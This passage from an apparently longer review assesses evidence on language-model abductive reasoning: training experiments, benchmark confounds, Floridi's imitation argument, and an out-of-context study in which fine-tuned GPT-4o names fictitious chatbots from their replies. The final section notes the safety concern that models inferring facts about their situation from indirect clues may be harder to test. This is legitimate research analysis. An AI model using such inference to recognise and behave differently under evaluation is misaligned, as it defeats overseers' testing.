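Another comparison gives stronger evidence that specific practice matters, since practice at choosing explanations apparently does little for the ability to write them. The researchers trained two more versions of Qwen3-4B, one only on writing hypotheses and the other only on judging or choosing them. On NeuLR, where the model has to write the missing fact, training on writing raised the score from 35.0 to 40.3 per cent, while training on choosing left it at 35.0. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, rising from 31.5 per cent to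 41.3 after practice at writing and to 33.3 after practice at choosing.

The largest gain, 30.8 points, was the DeepSeek model's on MuSR's murder mysteries. Correctness-only training accounted for 30.0 of those points, so the rewards for coverage and direction added almost nothing there. They did help on average, and removing either one lowered the scores of both models tested by 2 to 3 points. The benefit of rewarding direction seems to conflict with AbductionBench, where correct and incorrect answers hardly differed in the direction of their reasoning. The reward may help in another way, such as by making models read the evidence before they commit to an answer.

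*CEDAR-GRPO* also reports that the trained DeepSeek model considered and eliminated more rival explanations, which training had not rewarded it for doing. But the researchers acknowledge that the LLM judge that rated these habits is the same kind of judge that supplied the training rewards.

The experiment has no matched deductive test, so it can't show whether practice closes the gap with deduction. Even after training, Qwen3-4B solved only two in five NeuLR problems, compared with 70.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 in the survey, so using a larger model can raise scores far more than training on 2,400 abductive problems did here.

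### Separate puzzles for deduction, induction and abduction

Hu and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each kind of inference, using puzzles that a program can generate and check:

- **Deduction:** find truth values that make a set of logical formulas true, or report that none exist.
- **Induction:** find the missing number in a sequence that follows a hidden pattern.
- **Abduction:** decide whether a goal can be reached from known facts through a network of rules, and give the shortest supporting chain.

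They used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. They then merged the three copies by adding up their parameters with weights of 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction, which they had chosen because they worked best. The table gives the average score on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science:

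| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the original | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| deduction puzzles | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| induction puzzles | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| abduction puzzles | 36.5 | 46.6 |
| merged copy | 37.8 | 48.1 |

All three kinds of puzzle helped a little. For the larger model, the merged copy did no better than the copy trained only on deduction. Further training on mathematics then raised the merged copies to 39.0 and 48.8, compared with 37.8 and 47.4 for the original models after the same training.

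Hu and colleagues also report a gain of more than 10 points in mathematics if a problem counts as solved when any of the three copies solves it. They take this as a sign that the copies have complementary strengths. But a single model nearly always solves more problems with three attempts than with one, so the gain needs to be compared with the gain from giving one copy three attempts.

The experiment can't show whether training closes the gap, because none of the seven tests measures abduction. The abduction puzzle doesn't require abduction either. Suppose the known fact is that it rained, the rules are "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, the path is slippery", and the goal is "the path is slippery". The model can work back from the slippery path to the rain, but the rain is a known fact, so the model has found an ordinary deductive proof by starting at the end. Abduction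 requires adding something that the facts don't contain. The proof also isn't backward deduction, which would conclude that an antecedent is false.

The puzzle labeled "deduction" is in some ways closer to abduction. The model must propose truth values and check whether they fit all the formulas, much as someone reasoning abductively proposes hypotheses and checks whether they are consistent and entail the observation. A satisfiability problem can also be translated directly into an abductive one. The 32B model's larger benefit from this puzzle therefore doesn't show which kind of inference models need to practice.

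### Answer limits, rule order and disputed labels

Some of the measured gap comes from how researchers run the tests. The Keio experiment used the same ten-token limit for both tasks, which may have hurt abduction more if the models had already learned to recognize valid deductive patterns immediately. But more room for reasoning doesn't always help. When Salimi and colleagues compared reasoning chains of different lengths in AbductionBench, two of the three models were less accurate with longer chains than when they answered directly.

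The order of the rules had an even clearer effect. Listing the same DyVal rules from the root down more than doubled GPT-4's gap at the second level. If the gap came purely from the logic of abduction, it wouldn't depend on the order of the rules.

Another difficulty with tests of everyday abduction is that people disagree about the answers. Arthur's 120 participants chose the labeled explanation 78.8 per cent of the time. They scored 82.5 per cent on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, on stories that it got wrong. On stories that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, they scored 48.7 per cent.

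Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning and had not memorized the answers. That is plausible, but a simpler reading is that many of these stories have a doubtful label or two equally good explanations. Even a model that reasons well will lose marks on such stories, which lowers the best score anyone can expect on ART. Deductive tests don't have this problem because the definition of validity fixes the answer. The Keio problems and DyVal don't have it either, since their answers also follow from definitions.

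### Whether models only appear to abduce

A more radical view is that language models don't perform abduction at all. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and three co-authors argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) that models have a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance". A model learns which words tend to follow which others, and people's writing is full of explanations. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model will suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then name the battery as the most likely cause, because mechanics write that way. They argue that it doesn't understand cars and can't check its explanation against the world.

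Floridi and colleagues distinguish weak abduction, which proposes a plausible hypothesis, from strong abduction, which infers the best one. They grant that models seem to perform weak abduction, and even strong abduction when given the candidate hypotheses. They also predict that models will be prone to "over-abduction". A person may say that more information is needed, whereas a model tends to offer an explanation anyway, because its task is to produce a plausible continuation.

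They answer five objections:

1. **Models don't infer anything, so the comparison with abduction is misguided.** The comparison is only an analogy, they reply, but the resemblance is systematic because the training texts contain human explanations.
2. **Models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks.** They may have seen many similar problems, and a small change in the format can make them fail.
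3. **Models lack common sense and a grasp of causes.** Texts describe so many causes and effects that learned associations are often enough to imitate causal reasoning.
4. **Models' answers are often incoherent.** This is true of weaker models and poor prompts, but the resemblance to human explanation grows as models improve.
5. **Other kinds of model may work differently.** The argument covers only models that predict the next word or word fragment, which includes reasoning models, since their hidden reasoning consists of more predicted text.

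The second reply matters most and is the easiest to test. If success comes from familiar formats, models should fail on new problems with unfamiliar content. Some do, as GPT-4 did in the Keio experiment. But Kean and Boix-Adsera's small models judged conditionals correctly even when the sentences consisted of nonsense words, and the strongest models in ABD found valid formulas for more than nine in ten newly generated problems. Many of those formulas failed on new worlds, so the ABD result doesn't prove that the models are good at abduction, but it is hard to explain as the repetition of common explanations.

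The premise that models predict text also doesn't establish what they compute to predict it. The best way to predict the last line of a detective story may be to work out who committed the murder. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast between stochastic and abductive processes may miss some nuances. They could reply that working out who the murderer is requires a concern for truth, and that models lack this concern. But test scores can't confirm or refute that reply, because it is a claim about understanding.

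Their account also doesn't predict a lower score on abduction than on deduction. Deductive arguments are common in writing too, so a model that imitates its training text should appear to do both. Over-abduction fits GPT-4's failure to answer "neither", but not the cases where models answer N/A even though something follows.

### Explaining behavior with facts from training

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tried to rule out imitation by separating the facts from the observation. They borrowed two fictitious chatbots from an earlier study, Pangolin, which always answers in German, and Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers. They added a third, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, which described how it behaves but contained no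 examples of it talking.

In the first experiment, the prompt presented sample replies from one chatbot as the model's own earlier replies, and the model had to give its name and describe its behavior. To answer "Pangolin", it had to connect the German replies in the prompt with a description from its training. No training text paired the name with a German reply.

When GPT-4o saw sample replies from Pangolin, it named Pangolin more often than it named the other chatbots, and more often than it did without any sample replies. It mostly failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three. GPT-4o named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies. Both models were better at describing a chatbot's behavior than at naming the chatbot, but that is a weaker result because the replies themselves show the behavior. Models without the fine-tuning never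 gave the names.

In the second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. The version that had already learned the chatbots' descriptions adopted this pattern more strongly than the version that had not. They connect this result to AI safety because a model that can infer facts about its own situation from indirect clues may be harder to test.

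The Pangolin result is evidence against the simplest form of the imitation view, because the model could not have copied the explanation from a similar example. But GPT-4o may only have associated the word "German", which appeared in Pangolin's descriptions, with German text in the prompt. Floridi and colleagues could accept that as a learned association. A harder test could include two chatbots that both answer in German, one only when the question is about geography. The model would then have to compare how well each chatbot explains the replies.

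The failures also have two possible explanations. GPT-4o may not have inferred that Axolotl explains the replies, or it may have been unable to recall the name from the behavior, as the reversal curse would predict if it was trained mostly to go from names to behaviors. Asking the model directly which chatbot uses words that begin with vowels would distinguish the two, because if it couldn't answer, the problem would be recall rather than abduction.

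The experiment has no deductive version of the task, so it can't show why models score lower on abduction. A fair comparison would give the same fine-tuned model the name "Axolotl" and ask it to reply as that chatbot would, which requires only inferring the behavior from the name.
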